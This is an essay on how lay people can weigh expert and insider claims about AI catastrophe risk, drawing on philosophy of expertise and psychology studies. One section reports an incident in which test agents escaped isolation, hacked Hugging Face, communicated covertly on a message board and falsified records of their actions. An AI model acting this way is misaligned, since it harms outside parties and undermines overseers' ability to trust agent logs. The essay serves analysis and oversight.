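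A statement that costs the speaker something can therefore be much more informative. The table adds two invented examples to the ones above.

| Statement | How often, if dangerous | How often, if safe | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff raise the alarm | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| An employee gives up a fortune to raise the alarm | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| An executive offers reassurance | 70% | 90% | 8% |
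| A prominent critic of the company offers reassurance | 5% | 40% | 1.4% |

Few employees would give up a fortune even if the danger were real, but that doesn't weaken the evidence when one of them does. The strength of the evidence depends only on how many times more likely an employee is to give up a fortune if the danger is real than if it isn't.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that he could keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

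The number of insiders matters only if they have separate evidence. Five independent alarms, each as informative as the one from the safety staff, would raise the probability from 10 percent to 78 percent. If all five people had read the same internal memo, their alarms might be worth little more than one. Outsiders usually don't know which is the case, which partly answers Mowshowitz's question about why people were surprised by evidence that insiders had been warning them about for months. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. That makes the team's finding more credible, since people are less likely to report something they didn't expect unless the evidence supports it.

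### Black-box expertise

In *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, an essay for the Prindle Institute, the philosopher Boyd (2023) criticises experts who announce a conclusion but withhold the method, evidence or reasoning behind it. His main example is an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. Dozens of news outlets repeated the figure, but McKinsey had based it on a "proprietary database" and the experience of more than 100 unnamed experts. Boyd also cites an alarming estimate by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance of catastrophe soon after AI reaches human level at perhaps 50 percent.

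Boyd accepts that it is often rational to take an expert's word, and that most people wouldn't know what to do with the evidence if they had it. He objects to claims that nobody could investigate even if they wanted to. People recognise experts partly by whether they give reasons, explain their views and respond to criticism. An expert who hides the reasoning removes these signs, which also makes epistemic trespassers harder to spot. Boyd mentions the film director James Cameron, who said he had warned everyone about AI in 1984. Cameron is easy to spot because everybody knows he makes films, but an eminent computer scientist who has never studied AI risk would be much harder to spot.

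The criticism of McKinsey seems fair. Boyd goes too far when he calls the basis of Christiano's opinions completely opaque, because Christiano has published long essays on how people might lose control of AI. Still, no reader could calculate the 50 percent figure from them. Publishing the reasons helps most people only indirectly. Someone who couldn't make sense of McKinsey's database would still be better off if a rival economist could examine it. Whether the audience can check a claim therefore matters less than whether someone independent of the speaker can.

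### Letting someone else look

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. A specific written claim is better than "trust me" because someone may later be able to show that it was false. But readers can rarely repeat the tests, and the company decides what to include.

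Outside reviews of two of these risk reports show what readers can miss. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) saw some of the unpublished material and agreed with the conclusion, but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

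In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it sounded more certain than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

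Employees can also make private evidence public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda signed it, and six others signed anonymously. The group wrote that AI companies hold much private information about their systems' abilities and risks but have only weak obligations to share it. Confidentiality agreements keep employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks do not involve breaking the law. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let employees anonymously contact the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

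The letter's signatories were mainly asking for conditions under which evidence that AI is dangerous could come out, and the letter is not itself much evidence of that danger. Protecting employees who speak out has a drawback, because a warning is a weaker sign of sincerity when the speaker loses nothing by giving it. The drawback is worth accepting if the employee can hand over documents, since an investigator can then study those and worry less about her motives.

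Such disclosures are still risky. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public cannot tell who is right because the evidence is private.

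### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents, and it disclosed its involvement on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

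Insiders can have information without understanding it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them knowing more. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' activity, but the people in charge had not understood them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know that the board existed.

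OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents had cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and taken on one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A company gains little by admitting such things, so the admissions are easier to believe. But Hugging Face had already published its own technical account, so OpenAI could not have denied the break-in.

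OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two first planned. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and focused on one week in July. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although METR says it removed nothing important beyond what the published report notes.

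METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and the agents were often unreliable. The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators are rarely this open about their incentives, and the openness helps readers decide how much to trust them.

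The investigation established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would check how they had got their answers. Journalists had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents already knew how to produce them. OpenAI's account of the same day, which drew partly on this investigation, also describes the agents' worry about the scorer. The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained a successful falsification, always on a small scale. This matters beyond one test because companies use such records to supervise their agents.

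Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later called the incident a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She was already worried about AI, so one would expect her to be alarmed, but her surprise suggests that the transcripts contained more than she had anticipated.

Some of the evidence is still private. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so the public can't judge whether better instructions, Schmidt's remedy for deception, would have made a difference. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation would also examine whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

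### Have the embedded evaluators started work?

Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does external testing and would benefit from more of it, but it is right about the timing. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with about as much access as its employees.

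Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to a redaction in public. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, for example, needs approval to publish.

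Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work honestly, but a favourable verdict from it would be weaker evidence, because outsiders would expect a business partner to give one more often anyway.

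METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on November 5, shows how much an outsider can learn with good access and how little of it may reach the public. McCandlish says this work began well before the September promise and is separate from it. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and put the current pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR isn't selling the models, but METR still depends on AI companies for access. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so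 readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Even full access would not settle every question. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much about a model outside the tested settings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall well short of employee-level access. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI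 uses only internally.

A team of six at Apollo has four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

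## How can a non-expert decide which expert to believe?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, while LeCun considers the danger effectively zero. Someone who can't follow either man's research may still have to judge how much to believe each of them, if only to decide how to vote.

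The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. His novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to settle the dispute. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that might help a novice in a similar way:

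- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Judging an argument from outside

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't judge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. A claim about what a model's internal numbers represent is esoteric, while the claim that a company may lose customers if it delays a product is exoteric. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns how companies and governments behave, so a lay reader can judge more of it than she could of a dispute about particle physics.

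When a novice can't check the experts' claims herself, she can watch how they argue. If one expert has a reply to every objection and the other has none, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first expert knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the replies are correct. He puts much less weight on quick and fluent answers, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are.

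The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about what novices can do. In one of her examples, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats his claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't replied to the evidence. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, that would have been a reply, and the reader would have had to find out whether it was true.

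The same test is useful for the Asimov debate. Rush was right that there was nothing biological about "growing" an AI, but she addressed the word rather than Soares's point that nobody writes the weights. Soares's joke about the nuclear plant likewise didn't answer Rush's doubt that AI was anywhere near so dangerous. An unanswered objection means less on stage, where a moderator may change the subject before anyone can reply, than in a written exchange, where both sides have had weeks to think.

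Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, argued in his 2007 essay "Argument Screens Off Authority" that an expert's standing matters mainly as evidence that she has good arguments. Once a listener knows the arguments, the expert's standing adds little, just as today's forecast adds little for someone who has looked out of the window. Yudkowsky conceded that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the listener hasn't heard.

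His principle also requires a listener who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose good arguments lead to true conclusions 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent of the time, and that eminent experts give good arguments 80 percent of the time and amateurs 20 percent. The table shows how likely a speaker's conclusion is to be true.

| What the listener knows | Eminent expert | Amateur |
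|---|---|---|
| Only who is speaking | 78% | 42% |
| The argument seems good to her, and she judges arguments correctly 60% of the time | 81% | 46% |
| The argument seems good to her, and she always judges arguments correctly | 90% | 90% |

The better a listener can judge an argument, the less it matters who is making it. The speaker's identity makes no difference to a perfect judge, but for a listener who is right only 60 percent of the time, it matters almost as much after she hears the argument as it did before. The same person may be good at judging claims about why AI companies race each other and poor at judging claims about a model's weights, so she should defer more on the weights.

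### Counting the experts

Siding with the expert who has more colleagues in agreement works only if those colleagues reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance of being true. An expert endorses it, and she would be three times as likely to do so if it were true as if it were false. Her endorsement triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Three such experts, judging independently, raise the odds to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. But if two of the three just follow the other one, the chance stays at 25 percent.

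Goldman shows why with a formula. If H is the claim, and X and Y mean that two experts endorse it, then

P(X and Y given H) / P(X and Y given not H) = [P(X given H) / P(X given not H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not H)]

A blind follower endorses whatever the leader endorses, so both probabilities in the last bracket are 1 and the follower adds no evidence. Someone who follows the leader only 40 percent of the time also adds none, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Additional experts add evidence only to the extent that they would have noticed if the leader was wrong. If the two followers in the example had checked some of the reasoning, and each endorsement multiplied the odds by 1.5, the odds would be 6.75 to 9, a probability of 43 percent.

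Long lists of signatories can be weaker evidence than they seem. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list doesn't show how many of the others had studied the question themselves and how many trusted Hinton, or how many people read the statement and declined to sign. Anderson cites a US Senate staff report that named more than 700 scientists who dissented from the view that people are warming the climate, even though the great majority of climate researchers held that view.

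Looking for a few signatories who came to their views by different routes is more useful than counting signatures. A virologist who has tested whether a model helps with dangerous experiments, a security specialist who has investigated a break-in by an AI agent, and a former sceptic who explains what changed her mind may together provide better evidence than 300 people who attended the same conferences.

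David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about followers is not always true. For example, it could fail because followers choose whom to follow. If many people trust Hinton because he was right about neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, the size of his following is some evidence about him, though a novice could also look up that history.

Goldman warns against simply siding with the larger group when experts are split, because the members of the smaller one may be more reliable or more independent of each other. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. The surveys of AI researchers show no consensus about catastrophe, so on her advice laypeople should suspend judgment about it.

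A novice who can't decide which experts to believe doesn't have to assume that the risk is zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group put the risk at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. If she averages the two, she gets about 10 percent. Even if she gives the sceptics nine times as much weight, she gets about 2 percent. But averaging gives a lot of influence to whoever gives the highest estimate. A crank who is certain of doom would add almost a full percentage point even with only 1 percent of the weight, so she needs some way to exclude cranks before she averages.

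### Credentials

A non-expert can use credentials to help decide which expert to believe. Goldman treats degrees and professional qualifications as a form of agreement among experts, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider the basics. Anderson ranks people from least to most expert: laypeople, people with a science degree, scientists from unrelated fields, scientists from other fields with relevant skills, those trained in the field, active researchers in it, and leaders who have won its major prizes. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and internet access can place a speaker in this ranking.

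Tyson, an astrophysicist, would be fairly low on the ladder for machine learning, and Rush, a statistician, would be much higher. Hinton and LeCun would both be at the top, so the ladder can't help anyone choose between them. It also ranks people within one field, while AI risk involves several. Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in physics was for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible, and is no evidence that he can predict what governments will do. Yudkowsky, who didn't attend high school or college, would be on the lowest rung. The ladder wouldn't count the more than twenty years he has spent writing about AI risk, though that work may not have made him right.

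Anderson also asks whether experts behave responsibly. She distrusts scientists who avoid peer review, refuse to share data without good reason, or habitually announce findings to the press before their colleagues have seen them. These tests are sensible for climate science, her main example, but they would disqualify nearly every expert on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and MIRI all publish important claims on their own websites without waiting for journal review, and companies often withhold their data.

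Even in better-organised sciences, some philosophers doubt that Anderson's method is as easy as she suggests. She would have people establish that a consensus exists by consulting surveys of experts and reviews of the scientific literature, and few schools teach anyone to do that well.

### Interests on both sides

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that difference could be innocent, for example if companies mostly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising. Still, a novice who knew nothing else would have good reason to trust the non-profits' studies more.

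AI companies want sales and campaign groups need donations, but individuals have interests too. Anyone who owns shares in an AI company may lose money if governments restrict its products, and Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to sell. People who have given the same warning for decades would also lose standing among their friends and colleagues if they decided it was mistaken.

Sceptics have similar interests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who argue that AI is a normal technology, made their names partly with the book *AI Snake Oil*. LeCun has founded a company that works on alternatives to language models, so he stands to gain if investors conclude that language models are a dead end.

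A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman's example is researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they compete for funding. AI companies and the people who warn about them both gain from describing AI as extremely powerful. So when Anthropic and MIRI agree that much more capable systems are coming, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

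Most prominent speakers have some interest in the debate, so discovering a speaker's interest rarely settles whom to believe. Speaking against one's own interest is more informative. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of a technology he had spent his career developing. Like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement, his departure is mainly evidence of sincerity.

### Two failed predictions

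Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Predictions that only an expert can make often become easy for anyone to check. In his example, an ordinary person in 2000 can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack.

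Hinton and LeCun have each made at least one confident prediction that failed. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), he has since withdrawn that advice, and the Mayo Clinic, which now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, has 55 percent more radiologists than when he gave it.

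In January 2022, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it. He thought no text explained this, because everyone finds it obvious. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, correctly answered questions about situations like this.

Hinton was mostly wrong about how hospitals would use the technology, since radiologists do much more than read scans and hospitals found plenty of work for them. LeCun was wrong about what a model can learn from text. A novice should therefore trust Hinton somewhat less about how quickly AI will replace people, and LeCun somewhat less about what language models will never do. Neither mistake is much evidence about whether people could lose control of AI. LeCun could still be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, although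 one of his reasons turned out to be wrong.

A single failed prediction is limited evidence about an expert's reliability, especially if an opponent picked it. Suppose a good forecaster is right 80 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent of the time, and a novice starts out thinking that an expert is equally likely to be either. If she picks one of his predictions at random and it turns out to be wrong, the chance that he is a bad forecaster rises to 71 percent. But if a critic searched through twenty of his predictions for a mistake, the critic would find one 99 percent of the time even if the expert were a good forecaster, so hearing about it should hardly change her mind. She would learn more from a complete, dated list of his predictions, which superforecasters have but most AI experts do not.

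Some current disputes will add to these records. Kokotajlo's AI 2027, a 2025 scenario, describes AI agents outperforming people at virtually every task within about two years. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. By the end of 2027, ordinary people will be able to tell which forecast was closer on speed. But Kokotajlo's warning about losing control could still be right even if his dates are wrong, because a dangerous technology can arrive later than predicted.

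### Cognitive islands

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, examines fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert. In most fields, outsiders have some way to check expertise. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and people can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. Particle physics has no such simple test, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. A cognitive island is a field that has no test outsiders can understand and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely examples. He uses the term "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, and suggests that high-end finance was something like this before the mortgage crash.

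Anyone can see that a chatbot answers questions, which is a good reason to trust machine-learning researchers about how to build one. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about catastrophe, because no working product depends on their forecasts of an AI takeover being right. The question of catastrophe seems harder for outsiders to judge. They can check some steps in the argument, such as whether agents cheat on tests, but not the conclusion.

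On an island, people risk what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, in which they use mistaken beliefs to choose experts, who then strengthen those beliefs. Suppose one reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and another thinks there is a 40 percent chance. Each finds the experts who share their leaning the most sensible and consults three of them, doubling the odds in favour of that leaning each time. The worried reader goes from 60 to 92 percent and the calmer one from 40 to 8 percent, although neither has learned anything new about AI. Nguyen stresses that this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. A reader can reduce the danger by deciding how to choose experts before finding out what they conclude.

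### Does expert authority depend on the public?

In 2025 the philosophy journal Diametros published an exchange about whether experts have authority if the public doesn't trust them. The main example was a disagreement about vaccinating healthy children aged 12 to 15 against Covid-19. In September 2021 the British government's vaccine advisers declined to recommend it, while officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it.

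Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) began the exchange with *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*. They argue that Goldman's list would have been of little use to a parent, because the experts on each side may have had similar credentials and records, and most parents couldn't assess the statistics. Giubilini and colleagues conclude that on matters affecting the public, being an expert partly means having the public's trust. They want experts to earn that trust by being open about uncertainty, disagreement and the values behind their advice.

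Jamie Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that an expert can be in the best position to know something even if nobody believes her, like Cassandra in Greek myth. His real-life example is the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea. In 1995 Shell planned to sink it, but gave in to environmental groups and took it apart on land. Everyone involved later accepted that sinking it would have been better for the environment.

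The disagreement is partly about the word "authority". Giubilini and colleagues define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts, while Watson means being the person others ought to believe. When the clip of Tyson's call for a treaty spread, the call gained authority in the first sense but not in Watson's. The added trust may affect what governments do, but it gives a novice no reason to think Tyson was right.

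They also disagree about whether openness helps people choose. Watson argues that impostors can fake humility and honesty as well as other signs of expertise. He is right that "I might be wrong" is easy to say. A specific commitment is harder to fake. If an AI expert names a result that would change her mind if it appeared by 2028, her critics can hold her to it.

Watson would rather people ask experts they already know in related fields. Someone whose sister works in computer security could ask her whether a report about AI hacking makes sense. Her judgment would be valuable, but it would cover only one step in the argument about catastrophe.

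The exchange also shows that experts can give conflicting advice without disagreeing about the facts. In *Expertise, Trust and Transparency in Vaccine Policy*, Nowak summarises Lucie White's argument that the two countries' advisers were applying different values. The British advisers considered only the children's health, while the Americans considered a wider range of benefits to the whole population. AI experts who agree about the size of a risk may also disagree about whether it is worth taking, and a novice doesn't have to defer to them on that question.

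### Which evidence separates the experts best?

On AI risk, Goldman's five kinds of evidence are useful in roughly this order:

1. How experts answer objections. Nearly every prominent expert has published arguments that others have criticised, and many of the disputed steps are ones a lay reader can follow. This evidence also covers the whole argument, from what a model can do to how governments would react.
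2. Track records. A complete list of dated predictions would be better evidence than any debate about how fast AI will improve. It comes second because few experts have one, and because nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes of this kind.
3. Interests. They are often easy to look up, but people on every side have them. They help most when an expert says something that is costly for her to say.
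4. Agreement among other experts. Researchers are divided about catastrophe, and outsiders seldom know who has influenced whom. If groups with different methods and opposing interests came to agree, this would move to the top of the list.
5. Credentials. They help to exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but there are distinguished researchers on both sides, and no degree or prize covers all the fields involved.

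## How do audiences and governments respond to claims of expertise on AI?

People seldom apply philosophers' criteria for judging experts before deciding whether to believe one. Psychologists have found that meaningless mathematics can impress readers, that people overestimate how well they can explain things, and that doubts about a speaker's motives also lower an audience's opinion of the speaker's knowledge. Most of this research is not about AI, but it suggests what to look for in public arguments about AI.

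### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether readers think more highly of research when it contains meaningless mathematics. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science mid-career and suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics.

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through an online labour market and paid them 50 cents each. All said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of two abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of the first abstract for half of the participants and to the end of the second for the other half. The sentence contained an equation for "sequential effects", which he had adapted from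 an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned such effects.

Switching the equation between the abstracts matters because one abstract may be better than the other. Suppose readers would give the first 60 and the second 70 without the equation, and the equation adds 5 to either score. When the equation is in the first abstract, that abstract's advantage over the other is 65 − 70 = −5. When it is in the second, the advantage is 75 − 60 = 15. The average of the two is 5, the equation's true effect.

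The table shows Eriksson's results. The last column gives the range in which the true average probably lies, calculated from his averages and the spread of the ratings.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
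| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation raised ratings by about 5 points out of 100, a small effect compared with the differences between individual readers. People with technical degrees did not give higher ratings when the equation was included. There were too few people with medical degrees to say much about them. Practice at reading research didn't help, since people who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson admits that something other than mathematical training might explain the technical group's result. He also cites a 2008 experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

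If the same thing happens with AI, Rush's appeal to the equation may have seemed stronger to much of the museum's audience than it was. A forecast of catastrophe given to a decimal place might benefit in the same way. But Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with the research, whereas a language model's equations do describe the model. A listener who takes them seriously is misled only if she also treats them as support for a conclusion about danger that doesn't follow from them.

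Awe may also affect how people feel about the technology. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. The finding is about willingness to use AI, and someone can be eager to use a chatbot while thinking the technology is dangerous.

### How well can people explain what they think they understand?

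In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave a final rating.

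People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Gaps in understanding a mechanism are harder to notice, because someone who has used zips all her life may never have had to say what the slider does to the teeth, whereas someone who can't name the capital of Mongolia notices at once.

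Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's confidence in their understanding of other things. In three experiments with 831 people in total, participants rated their understanding of several things, tried to explain one of them, and rated them all again. After trying to explain a zip, for example, people lowered their rating of how well they understood how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing. People seem to have dropped out of the groups at different rates, which could distort the comparison, but the effect was smaller in the experiment where the rates differed more.

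Meyers and colleagues list several possible causes of the illusion. People may confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works, or having access to information with knowing it. Both mistakes seem easy to make about AI, since anyone can see what a chatbot does and look up the formulas. A person who has learned the basic equations may make a subtler mistake. She can explain how a model turns scores into probabilities, and may feel that she could also explain why an agent edits a test it was supposed to pass. Asking her to write out the steps would be a fair test, and it would be just as fair to ask someone who is certain of doom to write out each step from present systems to extinction.

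Making people aware of their ignorance could lead them to rely more on experts. In earlier experiments by the same laboratory, people tried to explain how an economic policy worked, such as the effect of trade with China on the American economy. Afterwards they moved further towards a consensus attributed to professional economists than towards one attributed to the public. The same happened when they had instead tried to explain how a helicopter flies.

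But people who have just felt ignorant are not always easier to persuade. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports that trying to explain a political policy can make people less open to an argument about it, although the researchers expected the opposite. The paper also confirms, with a much larger sample than in earlier studies, that people think they understand a policy less well after trying to explain it. It notes that an earlier finding, that people's positions become less extreme, has not replicated consistently. These results don't contradict the finding on deference to economists, because deferring to an expert is different from being open to an argument. An audience that has lost confidence in its own understanding might follow the most eminent speaker without paying more attention to anyone's reasons.

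### Knowledge and good intentions

People want more from experts than knowledge. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) distinguishes expertise from integrity, which includes honesty and keeping to scientific standards, and from benevolence, which is concern for other people. The researchers developed their questionnaire with groups of 237 and 345 people, then tried it out on another 137, who read a blog post about neurology and rated six possible authors from 1 to 7 on each quality.

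| Description of the author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has studied medicine for three semesters | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognised professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Colleagues say he withheld findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Pledges to publish all his data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Accused of putting profit before a drug's safety | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
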